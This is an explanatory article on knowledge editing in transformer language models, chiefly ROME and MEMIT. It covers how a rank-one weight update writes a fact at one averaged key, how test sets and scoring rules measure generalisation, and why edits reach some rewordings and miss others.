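# How many activation samples a knowledge edit needs in order to generalise

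## What is a knowledge edit, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

Knowledge editing means changing one fact, or a batch of facts, in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. The usual motive is to avoid the cost of retraining a large model whenever a fact changes, such as when an office-holder is replaced or a company moves. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, add that a company or an author might want a model with specialised knowledge of their own products or books. Editing also serves as an experiment, because researchers who can change one fact cleanly probably understand something about how the model stores it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) for this kind of experiment, and it became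 the central method in this literature.

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", an unedited GPT model continues with "Seattle". An edit changes the triple to (Space Needle, located in, Paris), and the edited model should at least continue the same words with "Paris". The new fact is deliberately false, so the model cannot have learned it in training and any success must come from the edit.

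An edit that held for only one string of words would not count as knowledge. A person who heard that the tower had moved to Paris would give the new answer however the question was phrased, and would not conclude that Seattle's library had moved too. Yet ROME works from only a few short texts that end in the subject's name. Whether these can be enough depends on what the method takes from them.

### From text to activation sample

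A GPT-type model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer leaves the vector in place and adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP, a small two-layer network. The running sum is called the residual stream. The model computes next-token probabilities from the stream's final state at the last token. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used repeatedly in these experiments, has 48 such layers and a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions.

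Attention carries information only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the last token of "Space Needle" can therefore depend on the text before it but not on the text after it.

The MLP treats each token separately. Its first matrix, $W_{in}$, stretches the normalised vector $x$, usually to four times its length; a simple function $\sigma$ suppresses the negative entries; and its second matrix, $W$, brings the result back to the original width:

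$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad m = W k$$

An activation sample is the vector that a researcher reads at one layer and one token while the model processes one text. For ROME, this is the vector $k$, called the key, at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL it has 6,400 entries. The key changes somewhat when a different sentence comes before "Space Needle".

### The second matrix as a memory

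Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave evidence in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that MLP layers work as a kind of memory. They treated each row of the first matrix as a pattern detector and the matching row of the second as the output when that pattern occurs. They sampled 160 detectors from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. Graduate students looking for what the texts had in common found at least one pattern for every detector and 3.6 on average, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes" or, in higher layers, texts about television shows. But a typical text activated hundreds of the 4,096 detectors in a layer at once. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's combined prediction matched none of the individual ones, which suggests that an edit should target the combination.

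Meng and colleagues took the combination as their unit. They treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The matrix stores a set of pairs $(k_1, v_1), (k_2, v_2), \dots$ if $W k_i \approx v_i$ for all of them at once. The key $k$ encodes the subject, and the value $v$ encodes what the model should recall about it. Geva and colleagues use "key" differently, for a row of the first matrix, which is fixed by training. In the editing literature, the key is the whole vector $k$, which changes with the text, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses the word for activations.

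An edit then adds a change $\Delta$ to the matrix so that the old key gives a new value:

$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v^*$$

The editor reads $k$ directly from the model but has to search by optimisation for $v^*$, an output vector that makes the model continue with "Paris" (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

The same equation shows why an edit may not generalise. A different prompt about the Space Needle produces a different key, $k'$, and the edited layer returns $Wk' + \Delta k'$. The edit therefore changes the layer's output by $\Delta k'$. The model gives the new fact if this change is large, but still answers Seattle if it is close to zero.

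The choice of the subject's last token is based on experiments in which Meng and colleagues disturbed the model's internal states and restored them one at a time. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still takes the key from that token, as the position that works best in practice.

### The inputs an edit might have to reach

"Generalisation" covers several demands of very unequal difficulty, and the difference lies largely in what each does to the key.

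Suppose only the words after the subject change, from "The Space Needle is in downtown" to "The Space Needle stands in the city of". The key is exactly the same, because tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the edited layer outputs the new value in full. The edit may still fail, because later layers have to extract the location from that output under different wording.

Adding text before the subject, however, changes the key. In "Tourists who want to see the Space Needle should book a flight to", the vector at "Space Needle" carries some information from the words before it. Ordinary rewording often has the same effect without anyone noticing. For example, "In which city is the Space Needle?" puts almost all of its wording before the name.

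An edit might also have to hold when a prompt uses another name for the subject. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls this subject aliasing, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates it with the musician Prince. After an edit changes who Prince's sibling is, a question about the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson should get the new answer. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test set for this that uses aliases from the database Wikidata, or synonyms from GPT-4 where Wikidata had none. Because the alias has different tokens, the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will produce a similar key.

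The last group is questions whose answers follow from the edit, such as which country the Space Needle is in. Some of these never mention the subject, so the edited key may not occur at all. The group also includes reversed questions, which *UniEdit* (2025) lists among its criteria for generality, along with rephrasing and aliases. Not every fact can be usefully reversed. If an edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, one can ask who Babur's son is. But relocating a landmark to Paris leaves no good reversed question, as *Editing Large Language Models* points out, since Paris has many landmarks.

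An edit must also have specificity, or locality, which means leaving facts that should not change as they were. These include the locations of other buildings in Seattle and the Space Needle's height and architect. *ALOE* (2026) separates the problem of what to write from the problem of which internal states should receive it, and calls the second the address problem. An edit whose address is too narrow memorises one prompt and misses its rewordings, while one whose address is too broad changes answers it should leave alone. How many samples an edit needs is largely a question about the address, because the editor uses samples of the subject in different contexts to infer where the subject's keys lie.

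### Scores and test sets

The standard scores compare the probability of the new object with that of the old one. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, define them much as the ROME paper did:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits for which the new object is more probable than the old one on the prompt used to make the edit.
- The paraphrase score is the same share on rewordings of that prompt.
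- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar, unedited subjects for which the old object remains the more probable.

An overall score takes the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them lowers it sharply. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on each new fact by ordinary gradient descent, it scored 100% for efficacy, 96.6% for paraphrase and 10.3% for neighbourhood. The harmonic mean of these scores is 25.5, compared with an ordinary average of 69.

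These comparisons are lenient. A model that completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Portland" would still pass if it rated Paris as more likely than Seattle. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already scored 22.2% for efficacy, because it sometimes rates the false object as more likely than the true one, and 78.1% for neighbourhood. An edited GPT-2 XL with a neighbourhood score near 78% therefore shows hardly any damage on this test.

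Two test sets dominate the literature. The older is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to train systems that extract facts from text by answering questions. Crowd workers wrote 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, with a blank for the subject ("Where did x study?"), and the researchers filled in the blanks to make more than 30 million examples. Editing researchers adopted the data later. The subset that Meng and colleagues used has 10,000 records, each with one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. One record pairs the correct fact that the Panzer 58, a tank, was commissioned in 1958 with an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. Scoring is stricter on zsRE than on the other test set, since the right answer has to be the model's most probable output.

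It tests specificity poorly because it uses randomly chosen facts, which are so remote from the edited one that even an imprecise edit rarely disturbs them. In the ROME paper's comparison on GPT-2 XL, all seven editors scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on these unrelated facts, while the unedited model scored 24.2%.

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues compiled to expose such damage, has 21,919 records of false facts. Each record has one prompt for making the edit, two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and its neighbourhood prompts are about other organisations based in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because their internal vectors should lie close to the subject's, which makes an edit most likely to affect them too. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered specificity on zsRE by only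 one point, but it lowered the neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 78.1% to 40.4%.

Most claims about generalisation rest on the paraphrase prompts, many of which open with an unrelated sentence. In a record that Meng and colleagues print in the paper on mass editing, the edit prompt is just "Percy Snow, the", and one paraphrase begins with a remark about something found in the Indomalayan realm before it turns to the position that Snow plays. The paraphrase score thus mixes the effects of new text before the subject and new wording after it, and a reader cannot tell from the score which of the two caused a failure. The score also does not cover aliases or implied facts, because every paraphrase inserts the same name into a template for the same relation. With two prompts per record, a single edit can score only 0, 50 or 100%, so the score is informative only over many edits.

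CounterFact remains in use. *EngramEdit* (2026), from October, reports 2,000 successive edits from it, tested on 4,000 paraphrases and 20,000 neighbourhood prompts.

### Four things that "number of samples" can count

ROME edits a fact from one key, 50 texts or 100,000 activation samples, depending on what you count.

| What one counts | What it determines | Number in the ROME paper |
|---|---|---|
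| Contexts for the key | Which inputs the edit responds to | 50 or 20 short prefixes |
| Contexts for the value | Which output makes the model continue with "Paris" in varied settings | The same prefixes |
| Background text for the covariance | Which stored associations the edit should disturb least | 100,000 keys from Wikipedia |
| Training sentences | The weight change itself, or a second network that predicts weight changes | One statement per edit for fine-tuning; 10,000 records for the specially trained rival editors |

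The background text consists of whole Wikipedia articles, with no special connection to the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues ran them through the model and kept the key at every token, whether or not it was part of a name. They did this once per model and reused the result for every edit. The contexts for the key and the value are specific to one subject, so the editor needs new ones for each edit.

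ROME's "single key" is itself an average. The model generates short random texts $x_j$, the editor places each in front of the subject $s$, and the key is the mean of the readings:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The main text of the ROME paper gives $N = 50$, with prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens. Its appendix gives 20, with ten prefixes of 5 tokens and ten of 10. The later paper on mass editing also reports 20 as the default in the released code. So the Space Needle edit occupies one direction in the layer's input space, but that direction is estimated from 20 or 50 contexts.

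Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* that the released code used the averaged key in some places of the update formula but a key read from the subject with no prefix in another. For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the inconsistency does no harm. But when the subject is a single token at the start of the text, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J produce an unprefixed key very different from the averaged one, and a single edit could then break the whole model.

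## How does ROME write a fact at a single key?

To make an edit, ROME reads a key for the subject, searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, and then calculates the change to $W$ that maps the key to the value. Meng and colleagues edit GPT-2 XL at layer 18 of 48, and one edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

### The key and the value

The first step gives the averaged key $k_*$, the mean of the readings over the random prefixes. The value takes more work. An editor cannot simply read it from the model, because the unedited model has no output for "Space Needle" that leads to Paris. The editor therefore treats the output as an unknown vector $z$. The model runs on the edit prompt, $z$ replaces whatever the MLP at layer 18 would have produced at the subject's last token, and the later layers carry on from there. Gradient descent then adjusts $z$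 until the model continues with "Paris". No weight changes during this search. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model with $z$ in place and $P$ is the original model. The first term is small when the new object $o^*$ is probable after the edit prompt $p$, whichever of the key's prefixes $x_j$ comes before it.

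The second term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The prompt $p'$ is "Space Needle is a", so the term penalises any $z$ that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Meng and colleagues give it a weight $\lambda$ of 100. They run at most 20 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, and stop early if the loss falls to 0.05.

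The penalty is necessary because the key is the same whatever follows the subject, so the layer outputs the new value whether the sentence is about the tower's city, height or architect. That one vector has to produce "Paris" and preserve everything else the layer used to contribute about the tower. A penalty on a single short sentence gives little protection to all that other information. Meng and colleagues call the resulting damage essence drift. When they used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a racing game, GPT-2 XL then described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

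### Deriving the weight change

The third step is pure algebra, and the rule comes from earlier work on editing image generators. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ the matching values. Suppose that training left $W$ as the matrix with the smallest squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The editor wants a new matrix $\hat W$ that has the smallest possible error on the same pairs but also satisfies $\hat W k_* = v^*$ exactly. This is least squares with an equality constraint. The usual method is to add the constraint to the error with a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$:

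$$\tfrac12\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v^*)$$

The derivative with respect to $\hat W$ is zero when

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first condition from this one removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$ and $\Delta = \hat W - W$, what remains is $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, or $\Delta = \Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$ provided that $C$ has an inverse. The constraint fixes $\Lambda$, because $\Delta k_*$ has to equal the gap $v^* - Wk_*$ between the output the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. The result is

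$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk_*)\; k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so $\Delta$ is a rank-one matrix. The column determines what the edit adds to the output, and the row determines which inputs receive it.

Because $V$ drops out, the edit doesn't require knowing which facts the layer stores. It requires only $C$, the covariance of keys over ordinary text. $C$ can be either a sum or an average over that text, because any constant factor cancels between numerator and denominator. This doesn't settle how much text a good estimate requires.

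The derivation assumes that $W$ is a least-squares solution, which is doubtful because training optimises next-word prediction instead. But the formula can be justified without this assumption. Of all changes $\Delta$ that produce the required output at $k_*$, it gives the one that minimises $\|\Delta K\|^2$, the total squared change in the layer's outputs on ordinary text.

The denominator explains the model collapse described earlier. It is always positive when the same key is on both sides of $C^{-1}$. If the two keys differ, as in the flawed code, the denominator can come close to zero and make the update enormous. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a graphical tool for trying out edits, by editing GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica. "China" is a single token and came first in the prompt. The denominator and the size of the update were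 both about a thousand times outside their normal range, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. An edit to Germany's capital did not cause the failure, because "Germany" was in the middle of its prompt.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, so that $\Delta$ is a row of two numbers. Let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

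and suppose the output at this key has to rise by 5. The matrix $C$ records that, over ordinary text, the first input has a mean square four times that of the second. Then

$$C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_*^\top C^{-1} k_* = \tfrac14 + 1 = \tfrac54, \qquad \Delta = \frac{5}{5/4}\,\big(\tfrac14,\; 1\big) = (1,\; 4)$$

At the key, the change in output is $1 \times 1 + 4 \times 1 = 5$, as required.

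Many other rows would also give 5, including $(2.5, 2.5)$ and $(0, 5)$, but they disturb other inputs by different amounts. The average squared disturbance over ordinary text is $\Delta C \Delta^\top$, which for a row $(a, b)$ is $4a^2 + b^2$. This is 20 for ROME's row $(1, 4)$, 25 for $(0, 5)$ and 31.25 for $(2.5, 2.5)$. ROME therefore puts most of the change on the component that is usually smaller in ordinary text, even though the key contains both components equally.

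### The results of 2022

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE with GPT-2 XL. It made the right answer the most probable for 99.8% of the edit prompts, the highest figure among seven editors. On paraphrases it did worse than two systems specially trained on zsRE, one of which reached 99.3%. ROME had no such training, so Meng and colleagues considered its result competitive.

CounterFact separated the editors much more clearly. The rivals there included several kinds of method:

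- Plain fine-tuning adjusts one layer's MLP matrix by gradient descent until the model gives the new fact.
- Constrained fine-tuning does the same but limits how far any single weight can move.
- MEND is a second network that converts the gradient for a new fact into a weight change, after hours or days of training.
- The knowledge-neurons method uses gradients to pick out about ten neurons or fewer and then rewrites the matching rows of the matrix.

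The table gives the main scores in percent, from 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. The paraphrase margin is the average probability of the new object minus that of the old one, in percentage points.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Paraphrase margin | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | −5.0 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 46.6 | 40.4 |
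| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | −3.3 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 12.2 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 65.6 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | −7.4 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 71.0 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 30.4 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 11.0 | 53.9 |
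| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 74.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only editor that did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. The version of MEND trained on CounterFact did slightly better on paraphrases, but only by producing the new object almost everywhere, including for about 94% of the neighbours.

Free text showed the same pattern. After a ROME edit that made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician or the inventor of a vaccine, depending on the prompt. After constrained fine-tuning, it described him as developing vaccines in one continuation and discovering radium in another. After a MEND edit, it also described Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, as working in medicine. Fifteen volunteers compared passages for 50 such edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's passage over constrained fine-tuning's as more consistent with the new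 fact. They found ROME's prose somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic fluency score had not shown.

Meng and colleagues also repeated the edit at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at the 18th layer. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, damaged other facts, or both. When they edited attention weights instead of the MLP, the model reproduced the new fact on the original prompt but did not generalise it. It completed that prompt by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but on a prompt about what the Eiffel Tower is, its output described the tower as a symbol of France and set the French Revolution in Paris.

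In 2022 these results were strong evidence that an edit at one averaged key could still work when the prompt was reworded, though how strong depends on what the paraphrase score measures.

### What a successful paraphrase amounts to

The paraphrase score records only whether the new object is more likely than the original, so it doesn't show how much the margin between their probabilities shrinks under rewording. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's average margin fell from 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt to 62.7 on paraphrases, while the score fell only from 100% to 96.4%. Because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, the new object's average probability on paraphrases was between 63% and 81%. The edit does carry over to paraphrases, but much more weakly than one would expect from the 96.4% score, and the average could include many paraphrases on which the model would have given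 a different answer.

The lenient rule is still in use. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes comparing the losses on the old and new facts as the widely used test of success. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes a newer editor, reports that score only for comparison with earlier work. Its main results require every token of the new object to be the model's most probable prediction, on the grounds that an edit is useful in practice only if it appears in the model's output.

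Under stricter scoring, ROME's paraphrase results on CounterFact drop by half. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a corrected version of ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models got between 96.5% and 99.9% of answer tokens right on the edit prompts. On paraphrases, they got 45.2% (Llama-2-7b-chat), 46.6% (Mistral-7b) and 42.2% (Llama-3-8b). These models differ from those tested in 2022, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference, but it probably accounts for most of it.

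Even this count is generous, because it relies on teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator feeds the model the question and the correct answer together, so the model predicts each answer token with the correct earlier ones in view. For example, an edit might be meant to teach the model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. A model that would have begun its answer with "John" still sees "Horacio" before it predicts the next word, and can get credit for predicting "Coppola". According to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), editing researchers have widely adopted teacher forcing, which systematically inflates their results.

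Yang and colleagues compared this kind of test with one closer to ordinary use, in which the prompt includes instructions, the model generates its own answer and stopping point, and another language model grades the result. They used QAEdit, which has 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and edited each model to correct the answers it had got wrong. On Llama-3-8b, ROME's success fell from 98.7% in the first test to 69.1% in the second on the edited questions, and from 86.5% to 57.0% on paraphrases. Six editors averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in published results.

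The paper attributes much of this to teacher forcing, but that was a minor factor for ROME. In separate tests on 3,000 of the questions, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 1.8 points with the bare question as the prompt and by 7.9 points with instructions added. Letting the model generate until it stopped lowered the score far more, from 95.4% to 47.8% on bare questions. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". This is a serious fault in an editor, but it is different from failing to generalise to a rewording. On CounterFact paraphrases, the realistic test hardly lowered ROME's scores (42.0%, 48.8% and 49.1% on the three models), probably because most of the answers are too short for teacher forcing or early truncation to help.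 A paraphrase success rate somewhat under one half is therefore probably the fairer summary of ROME on CounterFact for models of this size.

Benchmark questions can also leave out cases where no edit applies. Some editors leave the weights alone and keep new facts in an external memory, so they must decide whether a stored edit applies to each question. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, built such an editor, called INLAY, and tried all three of its possible actions on 1,689 questions from CounterFact and two other sets: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved text, or ignoring the memory and answering as before. A perfect chooser and a fixed rule that always used the memory both scored 78.74%. Ignoring the memory was never the only correct action, because every question was about an edited fact. When Singh deleted the relevant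 entry for half the questions, choosing perfectly gave a 4.2-point advantage.

ROME also determines implicitly which inputs receive the edit, through its row vector $k_*^\top C^{-1}$. Questions like these cannot show whether the edit affects too many inputs. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which Singh's count leaves out, test this for other subjects, but CounterFact has no equivalent for other facts about the same subject. The RippleEdits test set does. Over 100 of its edits, ROME lowered GPT-J's score on facts that should have stayed the same from 17.0% to 6.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 37.2% to 10.7%. A drop is to be expected, because ROME outputs the same new value for any question about the subject.

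Singh also ran ROME on CounterFact and got a paraphrase score of 75.7% on GPT-J, 55.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 23.6% on Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B score is weak evidence about generalisation, because only 28.5% of the edits on that model worked even on their own prompts. Yang and colleagues got 96.5% on that same measure and model with the same software library, so settings evidently matter a great deal.

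ROME's edits work in only one direction, a limit that paraphrase scores don't measure. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reversal are separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. In informal tests, a GPT-2 model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still gave the Colosseum as the famous tower in Rome and the Eiffel Tower as the one in Paris. Neither prompt names the edit's subject, the Eiffel Tower, so the edit has no key to act on.

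### How much the choice of layer matters

ROME is a locate-then-edit method. Its "locate" step is causal tracing, the experiment behind the choice of the subject's last token, which takes three runs of the model. In the first, a normal run on "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and the probability falls to 0.1%. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state, or a few neighbouring ones, from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state must have carried information about the answer.

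Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the single state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring one MLP output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at a time. Restoring MLP outputs this way recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They chose layer 18 as the centre of the MLP effect. For some subjects, an earlier token is decisive, such as "Mitsubishi" in Mitsubishi Electric and "Windows" in Windows Media Player, but ROME still reads its key at the subject's last token.

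The best layer for editing was among those that tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. But both results were averages over many facts, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the two do not agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability each edit achieved. If each fact were stored where tracing locates it, editing it there should work best. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

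Those percentages need some care because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance must come from that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. However, the result held when Hase and colleagues used the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and also on zsRE and GPT-2 XL. They then tried other editing methods and tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. It helped most clearly in an artificial task that copies the tracing set-up, in which the editor forces the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

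This finding undermines only part of the "locate" step. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than elsewhere, and that separate editing experiments favour MLP weights over attention. The finding counts against the idea that a fact has its own layer and that an editor should find it. They suggest instead that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, so the finding weakens their argument from tracing more than their account of how the model stores facts.

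In one case examined by Benz and colleagues, ROME appears to override the stored fact. They tracked which words GPT-2 XL favoured at each layer as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After ROME wrote "Germany" at layer 17, that word was already the favourite at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. One example cannot establish the point, but it suggests that the edit produces the answer by a route the model does not normally use.

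Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt can change the layer where tracing locates a fact. Tracing placed the Space Needle's location at layer 18 for one prompt and layer 14 for another, and the Eiffel Tower's at layers 12, 16 and 20 for three prompts. Someone who used tracing to choose which layer to edit would therefore choose a different layer for each phrasing of the same fact.

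Later work has found broad ranges of usable layers in other architectures. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME to Mamba, a recurrent model with no MLP layers, and got high scores at a range of early and middle layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studied models that write by filling in masked words. Across layers, average tracing effects and average editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another, where edits also worked well past the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

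In practice, an editor can use the same layer for every fact in a given model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer with the corrected ROME and compared the best layer for that fact with the best single layer for the whole test set. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, the single layer scored 98.7% on the edit prompt, against 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical facts, at 82.6% against 89.0%, but the layer chosen by tracing reached only 68.9%. They selected layers by success on the edit prompt and not on paraphrases, so the best layer for generalisation could be different. A separate set of facts was enough to find a good layer, so locating the edit requires no new activation samples for each fact. Each edit needs samples only from the contexts for its key and its value.

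## Why does an edit at one key reach some rewordings and miss others?

For another text about the Space Needle, with the key $k'$, an edit changes the layer's output by $\Delta k'$. Putting ROME's formula for $\Delta$ into this term gives

$$\Delta k' = g(k')\,(v^* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k') = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The number $g$ is the edit gain. Its numerator is the whitened similarity of the two keys, which is their product with the inverse covariance matrix placed between them. Its denominator is the edited key's whitened similarity to itself, so the edited key has a gain of 1. A text with a gain of 0.6 gets the layer's usual output plus 60% of the intended change, and a text with a gain of zero gets no change. Because $g$ is linear in $k'$, doubling the length of a key doubles its gain, and gains can be negative or above 1.

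In the two-input example, the edited key is $(1, 1)$, the mean squares are 4 and 1, and the output has to rise by 5. The denominator is $5/4$. For the input $(1, 0)$, the numerator is $1/4$, so the gain is 0.2 and the output rises by only 1. The gain is 0.8 for $(0, 1)$ and $(0.25 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.6$ for $(1, 0.5)$.

Cosine similarity to the edited key ranks these inputs differently from how much of the edit they receive. The similarity is 0.71 for both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but $(0, 1)$ receives four times as much of the edit. It is 0.95 for $(1, 0.5)$, but that input receives less of the edit than $(0, 1)$.

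The gain $g$ does not depend on the new fact. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), the paper on image generators that ROME's formula comes from, notes that the direction of the update depends only on the edited key and the overall statistics of keys. The gain on any given text would therefore be the same whether the edit moves the Space Needle to Rome or to Paris.

### Why common directions pass on less

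When the components are uncorrelated, as in the example, the inverse covariance divides each one by its mean square in ordinary text. Halving the first component of the edited key, which is usually large, gives $(0.5, 1)$ and a gain of 0.9, while halving the second gives $(1, 0.5)$ and a gain of 0.6.

ROME minimises the edit's effect on ordinary text, so it gives little weight to components of the key that are large in ordinary text. If a new text shares only such components with the subject, the edit has little effect on it.

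Real keys have correlated components, but a change of coordinates called whitening reduces the general case to the simple one. With $Z = C^{-1/2}$,

$$k_*^\top C^{-1} k' = (Zk_*)^\top (Zk')$$

so whitened similarity is an ordinary dot product between transformed keys. After the transformation, ordinary text has the same mean square in every direction. An appendix to *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* connects this with information. If keys follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$, the negative log-probability of a key is $\tfrac12 k^\top C^{-1}k$ plus a constant. A key's whitened similarity to itself therefore measures how unusual the key is, and the edit responds mainly to whatever makes it unusual.

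That helps specificity, because whatever the Space Needle's key shares with most other names' keys has little effect. It also makes the edit fragile, because a sentence placed before the subject may shift the rare components enough to remove much of the gain while barely changing the angle between the keys.

### What can change the key

In a left-to-right model, words after the subject cannot change the subject's key. Rewording them therefore leaves the gain at exactly 1 and tests only the value and the later layers.

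Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested MEMIT, the successor to ROME that writes many facts at once across several layers, on batches of 100 false facts. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT succeeded on 99% of the edits when each fact had its own subject, but only 38% when every fact was about John Smith. The John Smith facts had identical keys, and the layer cannot return different values for one key. When Dong and colleagues searched for a single value that served all the facts about him together, success rose to 71%. One output vector can evidently support many different questions about a subject, though not all of them.

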